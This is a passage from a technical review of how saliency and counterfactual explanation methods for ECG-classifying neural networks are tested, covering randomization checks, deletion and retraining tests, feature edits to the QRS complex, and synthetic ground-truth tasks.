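The researchers compared different methods' maps of the same ECG and network by Pearson correlation, after smoothing the maps to reduce noise. Two closely related versions of integrated gradients correlated at 0.96. The plain gradient agreed most with SmoothGrad, but neither agreed with gradient × input. Correlations between GradCAM and the other methods based on a network's internal activations were mostly below 0.10. The methods measure different things, so they aren't interchangeable.

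The researchers compared maps from networks that differed only in their starting weights. For most methods, the mean correlation between maps was between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided GradCAM had the lowest, 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, 0.82. Even for normal rhythm, where they expected only a few relevant segments, the average correlation was 0.57.

Randomising one network's weights step by step, from the output towards the input, lowered both the network's AUROC and every method's correlation with its original maps within the first three steps. For most methods the correlation ended near zero, but for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation it fell more slowly, and some remained even when the whole network was random.

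**Effect of changing the highlighted points.** The most relevant 1% of points were replaced with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little noise, and this was repeated until 30% of the input had been replaced.

| Method | Correlation after full randomization | AUROC after replacing 30% |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Above zero | About 0.50 |
| Plain gradient | Above zero | About 0.65 |
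| Gradient × input, DeepLiftSHAP | Near zero | About 0.65 |
| Most other methods | Near zero, except Guided Backpropagation | About 0.75 |
| GradCAM | Near zero | 0.92 |

Altering the points that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced the networks' AUROC to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Altering GradCAM's top-ranked points had little effect by comparison.

The main text describes no control in which the researchers replaced the same number of points at random. Without one, the AUROCs can be used to rank the methods but not to tell whether any of them did well. If random replacement had left an AUROC of 0.95, GradCAM's 0.92 would mean it had found slightly important points. If it had left 0.75, most of the methods would have been no better than chance, and GradCAM would have picked unusually unimportant points. This concern is realistic, because random maps scored relatively well on both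 perturbation and randomization when Löffler and colleagues included them.

The way the test replaces highlighted points may also explain part of the ranking. When those points are scattered, interpolation nearly restores the original voltage, so the main change is the added noise. The test then measures something close to what gradient methods use to rank points, which is how strongly a small change affects the score. Suh and colleagues had flattened whole stretches of longer recordings and found that GradCAM performed best among the methods they compared.

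To save computation, Arends and colleagues ran the randomization experiment on a single network for atrial fibrillation, a narrower basis than the rest of the study. A main sign of that condition is an irregular rhythm, which a median beat does not show. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether a QRS-centred map for RBBB, the case that matters most for the heartbeat studies, would persist after randomization.

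### Maps that differ because the networks differ

Arends and colleagues treat low consistency across seeds as a weakness of the explanation methods. They appeal to implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that compute the same function should get the same map. But their networks were only similarly accurate, which is a much weaker condition. The width model and the notch model both classified all 1,000 toy beats correctly, yet faithful maps of the two should differ.

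The plain gradient depends only on how the score changes as the input changes, not on how the network calculates the score internally. If two networks gave the same score for every possible ECG, their gradients would be identical. So if two networks produce different gradient maps for the same ECG, they must respond differently to small changes in it. Integrated gradients also depends only on the scores, if both networks use the same baseline.

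GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation use values from inside the network, so their maps can differ even when two networks compute the same function. Low consistency is more worrying for these methods, although it could reflect real differences between the networks. Arends and colleagues suggest that networks trained from different starting points reach different but equally valid internal solutions.

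Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by altering the points highlighted in network A's map, then those highlighted in network B's map, and measuring the effect on A each time. If the maps reflect real differences between the networks, altering the points from A's own map should lower A's score more. If altering the points from B's map lowers it just as much, the differences between the maps are probably noise. In a brain-scan experiment, Ismail and colleagues found that another network's map identified what the LSTM relied on better than the LSTM's own map did.

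Inconsistency between training runs limits what one match with clinical criteria can support. Suppose ten LSTMs trained on the same beats have coverages for RBBB between 35% and 85%. A researcher who trained only one might report strong or weak agreement depending on the seed. If the maps are faithful, the conclusion about that LSTM could be right, but it would not carry over to the next one trained in the same way.

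### Why SmoothGrad does well twice and fails once

SmoothGrad was the most consistent method across seeds and the best at finding points that affected the output, but its maps for the trained network still correlated somewhat with its maps for a randomized one. These results are compatible if SmoothGrad's maps combine what the network learned with a component that follows the ECG or the network's architecture and appears even without training.

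Suppose the first component accounts for 30% of the variation in every map, a figure invented for illustration. Maps from a trained and a random network would then correlate at about 0.3. If trained networks also share learned features that account for another 52%, their maps would correlate at 0.82. So consistency alone does not make a map good. A map of signal height would correlate at 1.00 across seeds because it does not depend on the network at all.

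The treatment of signs may explain some of the similarity that remained after randomization. Arends and colleagues used Captum, a software package whose plain-gradient function returns absolute values by default. If they kept that default, the plain-gradient maps, and probably the SmoothGrad maps, had already lost the signs that randomization scrambles. Adebayo and colleagues' results for integrated gradients show how much discarding signs can matter.

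A similar pattern appears outside cardiology. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a convolutional network that detects crop disease from photographs of leaves:

| Layers randomised | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map follows simple structure in the image. The gap between the two methods is large while most of the network is still trained, but small once all the weights are random. With only 40 images, the final difference between 0.18 and 0.26 is weak evidence that only one method depends on the weights.

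Binder and colleagues explain why even a faithful map may change slowly as layers are randomised. In the kind of convolutional network they analysed, large activations tend to remain influential after the layers above them are randomised. If one group of activations is at least ten times stronger than another of equal size, and its contribution under random weights is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. An ECG network with strong activations at the QRS complex could therefore still depend on it after partial randomisation. Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, add to this effect. In an image ResNet, the same family of network that Arends and colleagues used, randomising one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

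This helps explain a slow decline better than it explains correlation that remains in a fully random network. It also doesn't easily fit the early steps of the ECG experiment, where the AUROC fell quickly.

Results for the same method also vary between studies. Guided Backpropagation failed in tests by Adebayo, Löffler and Arends, but in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (2023) it was among the better methods on both the weight and label tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result can depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. When an image contains a single object on an empty background, trained and untrained networks may both highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight. A single heartbeat with one tall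 wave is closer to the single-object case.

A method can also fail the test for a technical reason. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) attributes its method's insensitivity to the last three layers of an image classifier to exploding gradients, and uses the test only alongside others. For SmoothGrad on ECGs, the most highly ranked points probably do affect the network, but a match between its map and the criteria may come partly from the component that needs no training. SmoothGrad did not fit the guideline regions especially well in Gumpfer and colleagues' comparison anyway.

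### The June 2026 letter

Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, accept the main conclusions of the Utrecht study but question how widely they apply. The ECGs came from one centre, all the networks shared one architecture, and nobody repeated the analysis on outside data. The Utrecht researchers also tuned the explanation methods by eye, stopping when further changes made no visible difference. The instability could therefore come partly from the data or the architecture.

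For recurrent heartbeat classifiers, the objection about architecture is more serious than the one about using a single centre. Ismail and colleagues found that architecture affected the quality of maps more than the choice of method did, and fading gradients give LSTMs a problem that these convolutional networks don't share. We can't use the Utrecht numbers to predict whether an LSTM's maps would do better or worse. The single centre matters less for the randomization test because the test compares two maps of the same ECG. Recordings from other hospitals could change the size of the remaining correlation, but they would not explain why SmoothGrad's map of the trained network resembles its map of a random one.

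Bhardwaj and colleagues also argue that tests of faithfulness don't measure how explanations affect clinicians. They call for randomized trials in which some readers see only the network's prediction and others also see an explanation. The trials would measure readers' diagnostic accuracy, whether their confidence matches it, and how often they overrule the network when it is wrong. The last measure is particularly useful because a plausible map might persuade a cardiologist to accept an error.

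Such a trial would show whether maps help readers, but not whether the maps are faithful to the network. A map that always highlights the QRS complex could improve a reader's accuracy on bundle branch block just by drawing attention to the right place. Adding a third group, whose maps come from a network with random weights, would show whether any benefit depends on what the trained network learned.

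### What passing the test shows

If randomizing the network's weights changes a saliency map, the map depends on those weights. A faithful map must depend on them because the network's output does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting explanation methods, therefore describes randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient.

Randomization tests are not sufficient, because pure noise would pass them. A method that drew new random numbers each time would get the best possible score, since its maps before and after randomization would be unrelated. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a common measure of image similarity, and conclude that the test should be used only as pass or fail. A method that keeps a correlation of 0.05 is not necessarily better than one that keeps 0.15, since it may just be noisier. In their experiments,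 Guided Backpropagation did poorly on randomization but clearly better than the plain gradient when they blurred the highlighted parts of the image.

*X-Beat* includes an ECG example in which passing this test established little. GradCAM maps from the trained network and an untrained one had a correlation of −0.038. The highest-scoring fifths of the two maps overlapped by 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.11 expected for two random selections. The maps clearly depended on training. But masking the image borders lowered the network's confidence by 0.559, almost as much as the 0.599 for masking the centre, where most of the trace lies. The network may have learned to use the borders as well as the heartbeat, or it may have reacted to the unfamiliar masks.

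The test also can't distinguish the width model from the notch model, because both have learned weights and randomising them would change both maps. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) studies networks that estimate from ultrasound how well the heart pumps. It measures a network's reliance on an annotated region separately from the map's overlap with that region. It replaces the region with similar-looking material and compares the change in the prediction with the change from replacing an equal area elsewhere.

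## Changing the ECG and using tasks with known answers

Researchers can make a similar comparison on an ECG, where a diagnostic criterion is often based on one measurable property of the trace. They can change only the width of the QRS complex, rather than replace the whole complex, and see whether the classifier's output changes accordingly. This tests claim A, that the model relies on the clinical feature, without a saliency map.

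### Editing one criterion at a time

1. Choose one criterion and collect beats from several patients that meet it, such as RBBB beats with a QRS complex about 140 ms wide.
2. Edit each beat so that it no longer meets the criterion, and keep the rest of the trace as it was.
3. Make a control edit to the original beat, in a part that the criterion doesn't mention. Scale this edit until the sum of its squared voltage changes equals that of the first edit.
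4. Run the trained network on all three versions and record the margin, which is the RBBB score minus the highest score of any other class.
5. Subtract one result from the other:

net effect = margin after the control edit − margin after the feature edit

The margin is more useful than the RBBB score alone because an edit can lower several class scores together. The control edit is there because any disturbance of the trace may change a network's output, including small kinks where the edited part meets the rest.

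| Criterion | Feature edit | Control edit | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRS duration (RBBB, LBBB) | Compress the complex from 140 to 95 ms | Raise or lower the T wave | Slopes within the complex, position of later waves |
| Pacing spike | Draw a straight line across the spike | Subtract a bump of the same shape from the T wave | Start of the QRS complex |
| Early arrival (PVC) | Move the beat to its expected time | Lengthen the gap between two other beats | Overlap with neighbouring waves |

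The last column shows a difficulty. Compressing the QRS complex from 140 to 95 ms removes about 16 of the 216 measurements in van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's window. Researchers can move the T wave 16 measurements earlier, which shortens the QT interval by 45 ms, or keep it in place and lengthen the ST segment by the same amount. Neither version changes the width alone. If both lower the margin equally, the T wave's position is probably not the cause. The slopes could be, since compression makes them about 1.5 times as steep in both versions. A third version could reduce the amplitude of the compressed complex until its slopes return to their original steepness.

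Researchers should remove a pacing spike from the raw trace before filtering, because replacing the spike with a line after filtering would leave the filter's ripples on either side. Removing the spike shows whether the network depends on it to classify the beat as paced. Researchers can also add a spike to a normal beat to see whether that is enough for the network to classify it as paced.

Researchers cannot edit the timing between beats when the window holds one beat and no information about its neighbours. The convolutional network of Fatima and colleagues receives the intervals between beats as separate numbers, so researchers can easily change them without altering the trace.

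### The width model and the notch model

The two toy models from earlier gave the same map for every RBBB beat because one uses the width of the QRS complex and the other uses a small notch inside it. Editing the ECG can tell them apart. The margins below are invented, and both models react slightly to any disturbance.

| Version of the beat | Width model | Notch model |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 140 ms, with notch | 4.0 | 4.0 |
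| Narrowed to 95 ms, notch kept | −3.0 | 3.7 |
| Control of the same size as the narrowing | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Notch smoothed out, width kept | 3.8 | −3.0 |
| Control of the same size as the smoothing | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Narrowing has a net effect of 6.6 on the width model and −0.1 on the notch model. Smoothing out the notch has a net effect of 0.1 on the width model and 6.9 on the notch model.

Compressing the whole complex also shrinks the notch from 12 ms to about 8 ms, or from four measurements to three. If the notch model no longer detected the notch, the margin would fall sharply and the model would look like a width model. To avoid this, the researchers have to redraw the notch at its original size after narrowing the complex.

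Narrowing the QRS complex in steps gives more information than narrowing it all at once. The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes probing models this way, for example by gradually raising the ST segment or lengthening the PR interval. For QRS width, researchers could test 140, 130, 120, 110 and 100 ms and plot the margin. A network that follows the clinical rule should change its classification near 120 ms. One that changes its classification at 105 ms also relies on width but uses a different threshold, perhaps because few of its training beats had widths between 105 and 120 ms. The plot can also reveal reliance on width that gradient maps miss, since they show almost nothing when a complex is so wide that the score has levelled off.

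### When either cue is enough

A model might answer "RBBB" if the complex is wide or has a notch. If a beat has both signs, removing only one doesn't change the answer, as in the earlier LBBB example, so single edits would wrongly suggest that the model uses neither.

Making both edits to the same beat reveals the dependence. The pattern across the four versions also shows how the model combines the cues:

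| Version of the beat | Either cue is enough | Both cues are necessary | Each cue adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, with notch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrowed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Notch smoothed out | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both edits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction is the original score, minus the two scores after single edits, plus the score after both edits. A negative value means that the cues can replace each other, and a positive value means that the model needs them together. Methods based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, average a cue's effect over every possible order of removing the cues. That average is 0.5 for each cue in all three models, so it would not distinguish them.

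The number of versions doubles with each cue, so five cues require 32 versions of every beat. Removing all the listed cues at once and then restoring them one at a time requires fewer. If restoring a cue brings the RBBB score back, that cue is sufficient on its own. The most useful result may be a score that stays high with every listed cue gone, because it shows that the network is using something that isn't on the list.

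For LBBB, researchers would have to narrow the QRS complex, turn the T wave over, and do both.

### What a deletion test measures

Most of the studies described so far deleted the highlighted points rather than editing a feature. Deletion is simpler because it doesn't require defining the feature. However, replacing the QRS complex with a flat line creates a kind of input the network was not trained on, so Gumpfer and colleagues avoided deletion.

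The replacement value also matters, and Goettling, Hammer and colleagues (2024) give an example in *xECGArch*. They trained two convolutional networks to detect atrial fibrillation in ten-second, single-lead ECGs. The short-term network processes 0.6 seconds at a time, and the long-term network processes the whole recording. Together they reached an F1 score of 95.4% on 986 test ECGs. The researchers ranked the points of each ECG with 13 explanation methods, then replaced them in order of importance and measured how soon the network's loss rose. They did this once with values interpolated from the neighbouring points and once with zeros. A method scores higher if the loss rises earlier.

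| Order of replacement | Short-term, interpolated | Short-term, zeros | Long-term, interpolated | Long-term, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.546 | 0.209 | 0.817 | 0.306 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.248 | 0.261 | 0.852 | 0.350 |
| Gradient × input | 0.270 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.712 |
| Random | 0.129 | 0.252 | 0.087 | 0.303 |

Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, came first and second with interpolation. With zeros it did no better than a random order. Gradient × input went from mediocre to first on both networks. (The paper's text gives 0.125 instead of 0.209 for one entry, which would make the reversal larger.)

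Part of the reversal follows from the arithmetic. If researchers replace the voltage x(t) with k(t), the class score falls by approximately

(x(t) − k(t)) × ∂s/∂x(t)

With k(t) = 0, this is gradient × input, so that method ranks the points by an estimate of the quantity that the zero test measures. With interpolation, k(t) is close to x(t) wherever the trace is smooth, so a high voltage no longer makes a point important.

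This choice also affects the comparison with cardiology. For recordings without atrial fibrillation, the short-term network's average map from deep Taylor decomposition highlighted the P wave, whose absence is a sign of atrial fibrillation. The average map from gradient × input highlighted the stretches before the P wave and after the T wave. Goettling and colleagues recommend deep Taylor decomposition, whose maps agree with the textbook criteria. If they had relied on the test with zeros, they would have chosen a method whose maps of the same network agree less well with those criteria.

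A respectable average can also hide explanations that fail on individual time series. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, show four artificial series in which a short burst of fast oscillation determines the class. They corrupted the 15% of points that DeepSHAP ranked highest, which lowered the classifier's score by 0.66 on average over the whole dataset. In two of the four series, though, the score hardly moved, and the selected points were scattered over the whole series instead of falling in the burst.

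They add that the fall also depends on how close an example is to the boundary between classes, as does the effect of editing a feature. Narrowing a complex by 10 ms may change a beat's classification if the complex lasts 122 ms but not if it lasts 160 ms. Researchers should therefore report the spread of net effects, preferably by patient, as well as the mean.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers delete the highlighted points from all the data, train a new network on what remains, and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. Deletions are not unfamiliar to the new network because it was trained on data that contained them. But as Wei and colleagues point out, the test then evaluates the retrained network instead of the original one.

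In the notch model's training data, every RBBB beat was both wide and notched. Suppose a perfect map highlights the notch, and the researchers delete it from all 1,000 beats and retrain. The new network learns to use width and classifies every beat correctly. Because accuracy does not fall, ROAR gives the map a bad score, even though the map was exactly right about the original network. The test measured whether the remaining data still contain enough information to predict the label.

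The deletions themselves can indicate the diagnosis. If the maps cover the whole QRS complex, the researchers flatten about 50 measurements in a 140 ms RBBB beat and 34 in a normal one, so the retrained network can classify the beat by the length of the flat line. Deleting the same number of measurements from every beat removes this cue, but their position may still differ between classes.

Turbé and colleagues proposed another solution in 2023, which Wei and colleagues adopt. They include corrupted examples in the training data from the start, so that the network they explain is also the network they test. This removes ROAR's main flaw, but the training may change what the network relies on. A network trained on many beats with pieces missing may learn several cues for each class, so that it can classify a beat from any one of them. The results would then be valid for that network but would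 be weak evidence about an LSTM trained on intact beats, such as the one from 2017. The corruption in the test also has to resemble the corruption in training, or the inputs will again be unfamiliar to the network.

### Counterfactual ECGs from a generator

Editing by hand requires someone to decide in advance which features to test. Researchers can instead use a generative model to create a counterfactual ECG, a version of the recording that would change the classifier's answer. They then look at how it differs from the original.

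Jang, Song and Jo (2025), in *CoFE*, describe how to make one. Their generator, a StyleGAN2 network, turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a 12-lead ECG. It learned to do this from 300,000 recordings in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients. A second network, the encoder, finds the code for an existing ECG. The procedure is then:

1. Encode the original ECG x as w₀ and rebuild it as x₀ = G(w₀).
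2. Calculate how far the classifier's output for the rebuilt ECG is from the desired class.
3. Change the code slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, and generate a new ECG.
4. Repeat, then compare the final ECG with the original.

They applied this to two convolutional networks, one that detects atrial fibrillation and one that estimates the level of potassium in the blood. A high potassium level typically makes the T wave taller and the QRS complex wider. For 1,000 recordings, they compared the originals with counterfactuals that pushed each output upwards:

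| Network | Feature | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | P-wave height | 0.09 mV | 0.04 mV |
| Atrial fibrillation | Variability of the intervals between beats | 46 ms | 85 ms |
| Potassium | T-wave height | 0.18 mV | 0.58 mV |
| Potassium | QRS duration | 96 ms | 122 ms |

Jang and colleagues conclude that the networks' predictions rest on physiologically meaningful features. Unlike a heat map, a counterfactual ECG shows the direction and size of a change. Arends and colleagues note that a highlighted T wave could mean that its height, its shape or the QT interval mattered. A counterfactual with a taller T wave is at least specific about height.

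But two features changed in each case, and the table doesn't show which of them moved the output. The loss contains one term, the distance from the desired class. Nothing in it penalises changes to the rest of the ECG. For a small step of size η, the ECG changes by approximately

Δx = −η × J × Jᵀ × ∂L/∂x

Here L is the loss and J is the matrix of how each point of the generated ECG responds to each number in the code. The last factor comes from the classifier, while J × Jᵀ comes entirely from the generator and spreads a change in one part of the ECG to any part that varies with it in the generator's output.

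Suppose the potassium network used only the height of the T wave. Many patients with very high potassium have both a tall T wave and a wide QRS complex, so the generator may have learned to produce the two together. When it raises the T wave from 0.18 to 0.58 mV, it could then also widen the complex from 96 to 122 ms. The table would look the same and would agree with the textbook on both features, but part of that agreement would come from the generator's training data rather than from the classifier.

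A later example from the same group leaves open whether every change in a counterfactual ECG matters to the network. In *ExECG*, Jang and Jo (2026) used a counterfactual to raise a convolutional network's probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712. They acknowledge that it may also contain irregular waveforms that can't be attributed directly to atrial fibrillation. In their potassium example, the T wave, the QRS complex and the PR interval all changed, but the saliency maps had not highlighted the PR interval. Jang and Jo interpret the PR change as clinically meaningful and missed by the maps. They may be right, but the generator may also have introduced a change that had no effect on the network's output.

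Researchers can determine which change in the counterfactual raised the classifier's output by testing the changes separately. They align the counterfactual on its R peaks with x₀, the rebuilt version of the original ECG. They then run the classifier on x₀ with only the new T wave copied in, with only the new QRS complex, and with both. If the T wave alone produces the whole increase, the QRS change was a side effect. The edits should start from x₀ rather than the original ECG because the encoder and generator don't reproduce the original exactly, and the reconstruction error could itself shift the output.

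The group's most informative test used networks whose tasks determined which feature a correct explanation should identify. In *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework* (Jang, Jo and colleagues, 2024), six convolutional networks each estimated one property of the ECG: the height of the P, R or T wave, the PR interval, the interval between beats, or the variability of that interval. In all six cases, the counterfactual changed the property in the right direction. This shows that the method can find a feature that matters. It doesn't show that the method leaves other features alone, because the main text doesn't report how much they changed, for example how much the R wave changed when the researchers asked for a taller T wave.

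They warn that a network that relies on artefacts may produce counterfactuals that contradict medical knowledge, and they advise using the method on well-trained networks. But such a counterfactual would be the most valuable result for someone looking for shortcuts. A shortcut that the generator can't produce, such as interference found only at another hospital, is a greater worry, because the search would then have to change the network's output some other way, perhaps by altering ordinary clinical features.

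*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) retrieves representative ECGs instead of generating signals freely, aligns them on the R peak and limits how much of the original ECG changes. This should reduce side effects, but a small change at the edges of the QRS complex can still alter its width and slopes together.

*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explains an LSTM that separated normal from abnormal heartbeats with 99% accuracy. A recurrent generator produced a change to add to each beat, and its loss penalized large changes. All 5,000 beats came from one patient with severe heart failure, so the test couldn't reveal a cue that identifies patients. The preprocessing also stretched every beat to the same length. A QRS complex of 120 ms in a short beat and one of 150 ms in a proportionally longer beat would look equally wide, so no explanation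 of this LSTM could show whether it used the clinical threshold for QRS duration.

### Networks that predict a height or an interval

Explanation methods are easier to judge on a task with a much narrower answer than a diagnosis. Wagner and colleagues, for example, trained networks to predict wave heights.

Besides the drift towards the R peak, the researchers measured whether the maps picked the right lead, for example V1 when the network predicts the height of the T wave in V1:

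spatial specificity = relevance in the target lead / relevance in all 12 leads

A map spread evenly over the leads would score 1/12, or 8%. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation did best in the six chest leads. The plain gradient did best in the six limb leads and varied less from one recording to the next.

Even this task doesn't have a unique answer, because only two of the six limb leads are independent and the ECG machine calculates the others from them. Lead I, for instance, equals lead II minus lead III at every moment. A network could therefore predict the T wave's height in lead I perfectly from leads II and III, and a faithful map would then score zero. Wagner and colleagues report that specificity was highest in leads such as V1 and V2, which share the least information with the rest.

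Similarly, a prediction that depends on a wave's height should also depend on the flat stretch of the trace that serves as the baseline, because height is the peak voltage minus the baseline voltage. The gradient at the baseline is as large as at the peak, with the opposite sign. Gradient × input would miss this dependence because the baseline voltage is close to zero.

In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to nine methods. They trained a residual network, also convolutional, to predict both intervals and amplitudes, then evaluated the heat maps using medical experts' assessments and an objective perturbation test. No method was consistently the best, although some were clearly worse than others. This weakens the case for recommending the plain gradient in general based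 on its success in the earlier study.

The criteria for bundle branch block depend more on intervals than on wave heights. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* reports that its convolutional network predicted QRS duration and the PR and QT intervals more accurately than trained cardiologists. Suppose the network places the start of the QRS complex where the voltage first exceeds a threshold. If the trace rises there by 0.02 mV per millisecond, adding 0.01 mV moves the crossing 0.5 ms earlier and lengthens the predicted duration by 0.5 ms. Adding 0.01 mV at the R peak changes nothing. A faithful map of QRS duration should therefore show relevance in two narrow bands, one at each end of the complex. A map with a single bright spot on the R peak would be wrong, even though the spot lies inside the QRS region.

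Researchers can test whether a saliency method can represent width at all by training one network to predict QRS duration and another to predict R-wave height from the same beats. If the method produces the same map for both networks, it can't support a claim that a classifier uses width.

Wagner and colleagues accept that the importance of QRS width is hard to read from a saliency map, so they tested it with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They trained a linear classifier to separate ECGs with a QRS complex longer than 120 ms from random ECGs without this feature, using the activations in one layer of the network. They then checked whether moving the activations towards the wide-QRS group, along a direction called the concept vector, raised the score for a diagnosis. They repeated this with ten concept vectors for each of ten trained networks per architecture. In both of their convolutional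 architectures, moving towards the concept consistently raised the score for LBBB and lowered the score for a normal ECG.

This is better evidence about width than a highlighted QRS complex. But recordings with a wide complex also tend to have notched R waves and inverted T waves, so the concept vector may represent any of these. Editing the width of individual beats while holding the notch and T wave fixed would separate the effect of width from theirs.

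### Planted cues and synthetic series

Researchers can also add an artificial cue to the training data. They might add a small bump to the flat segment before the QRS complex in 95% of the RBBB training beats and in none of the normal ones. After training, they would need to check that the LSTM uses the bump, since it may use the real signs of RBBB instead. To do this, they would add the bump to normal test beats and remove it from RBBB beats. If the LSTM's predictions change with the bump, it relies on the bump, and a faithful map must highlight that flat segment. A map that highlights the QRS complex instead would look plausible but miss the shortcut.

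Moving the bump from the start of the window to the end would also test for fading gradients. Ismail and colleagues did this for LSTMs with blocks of artificial data. Planting the bump in real ECGs would make the test more realistic, because the tall waves that attract relevance would still be there.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) present the newest framework for time series in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They get their known answers from drawings of artificial birds, whose species depends on the combination of parts such as beak, wings and tail. They trace each bird's outline and record the distance from every point on it to the centre, which gives a series of up to 1,251 values. They measure a part's importance by removing it from the drawing, tracing the outline again and recording how the classifier's output changes.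 The training data include birds with missing parts, so these altered inputs resemble ones the classifier was trained on.

The classifier combines the outputs of many random convolutional filters with a linear model, and is not a neural network. It reached an F1 score of only 0.63 on 47 species. This low score doesn't invalidate the test, because the reference describes what the classifier depends on, whether or not its predictions are correct. Similarity below ranges from 0 to 1, and a ranking score of 0.5 is chance.

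| Method | Similarity to measured importance | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

RISE, which masks random stretches of the series and averages the effects, ranked first, but its similarity was only about half of the maximum. It also had an advantage, because the reference was made by removing parts of the series. KernelSHAP found practically nothing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest this was partly because it treated each time step as a separate feature and partly because they gave it only a small set of background examples.

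The reference has two weaknesses that the heartbeat edits share. The researchers remove one part at a time, so if either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, both get an importance of zero. Removing a wing can also shorten the outline, which would move everything after it to an earlier position, just as narrowing a QRS complex moves the T wave. The researchers align the two series by keeping the centre of the bird fixed, which keeps the distances comparable but wouldn't prevent such a shift.

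### From a test task to an arrhythmia classifier

A method that finds the T wave in a height-prediction task may still fail on RBBB. Predicting a height is nearly linear, because each extra 0.1 mV at the peak should add 0.1 mV to the prediction. The gradient is then nearly the same everywhere and describes the network well. A classifier's score, however, can level off, and the classifier can accept one ECG sign in place of another. In either case, the gradient may be close to zero at a feature the network uses.

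Planted cues also differ from clinical ones. A planted bump sits in one place and is either present or absent, so locating it doesn't show that a saliency method can represent a duration, a pattern across leads or the prematurity of a beat.

The best-performing method has also differed in almost every test. The plain gradient did best for wave heights, deep Taylor decomposition for atrial fibrillation with interpolated values, gradient × input for the same networks with zeros, and RISE for the bird classifier. All the networks except the bird classifier were convolutional. None of the tests covered an LSTM, whose maps are also affected by fading gradients.

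Researchers can narrow the gap by changing only the task. They can train an LSTM of the same size, on the same 216-step windows and the same patients, to predict QRS duration, and discard any explanation method that fails to highlight the start and end of the QRS complex. A method that fails on this simple task deserves little trust on RBBB. The remaining methods are reasonable candidates, which the feature edits can then test on the classifier itself. If narrowing the complex changes one trained LSTM's output but not another's, while a method's maps look the same for both, that method can't distinguish a network that relies on QRS width from one that doesn't.
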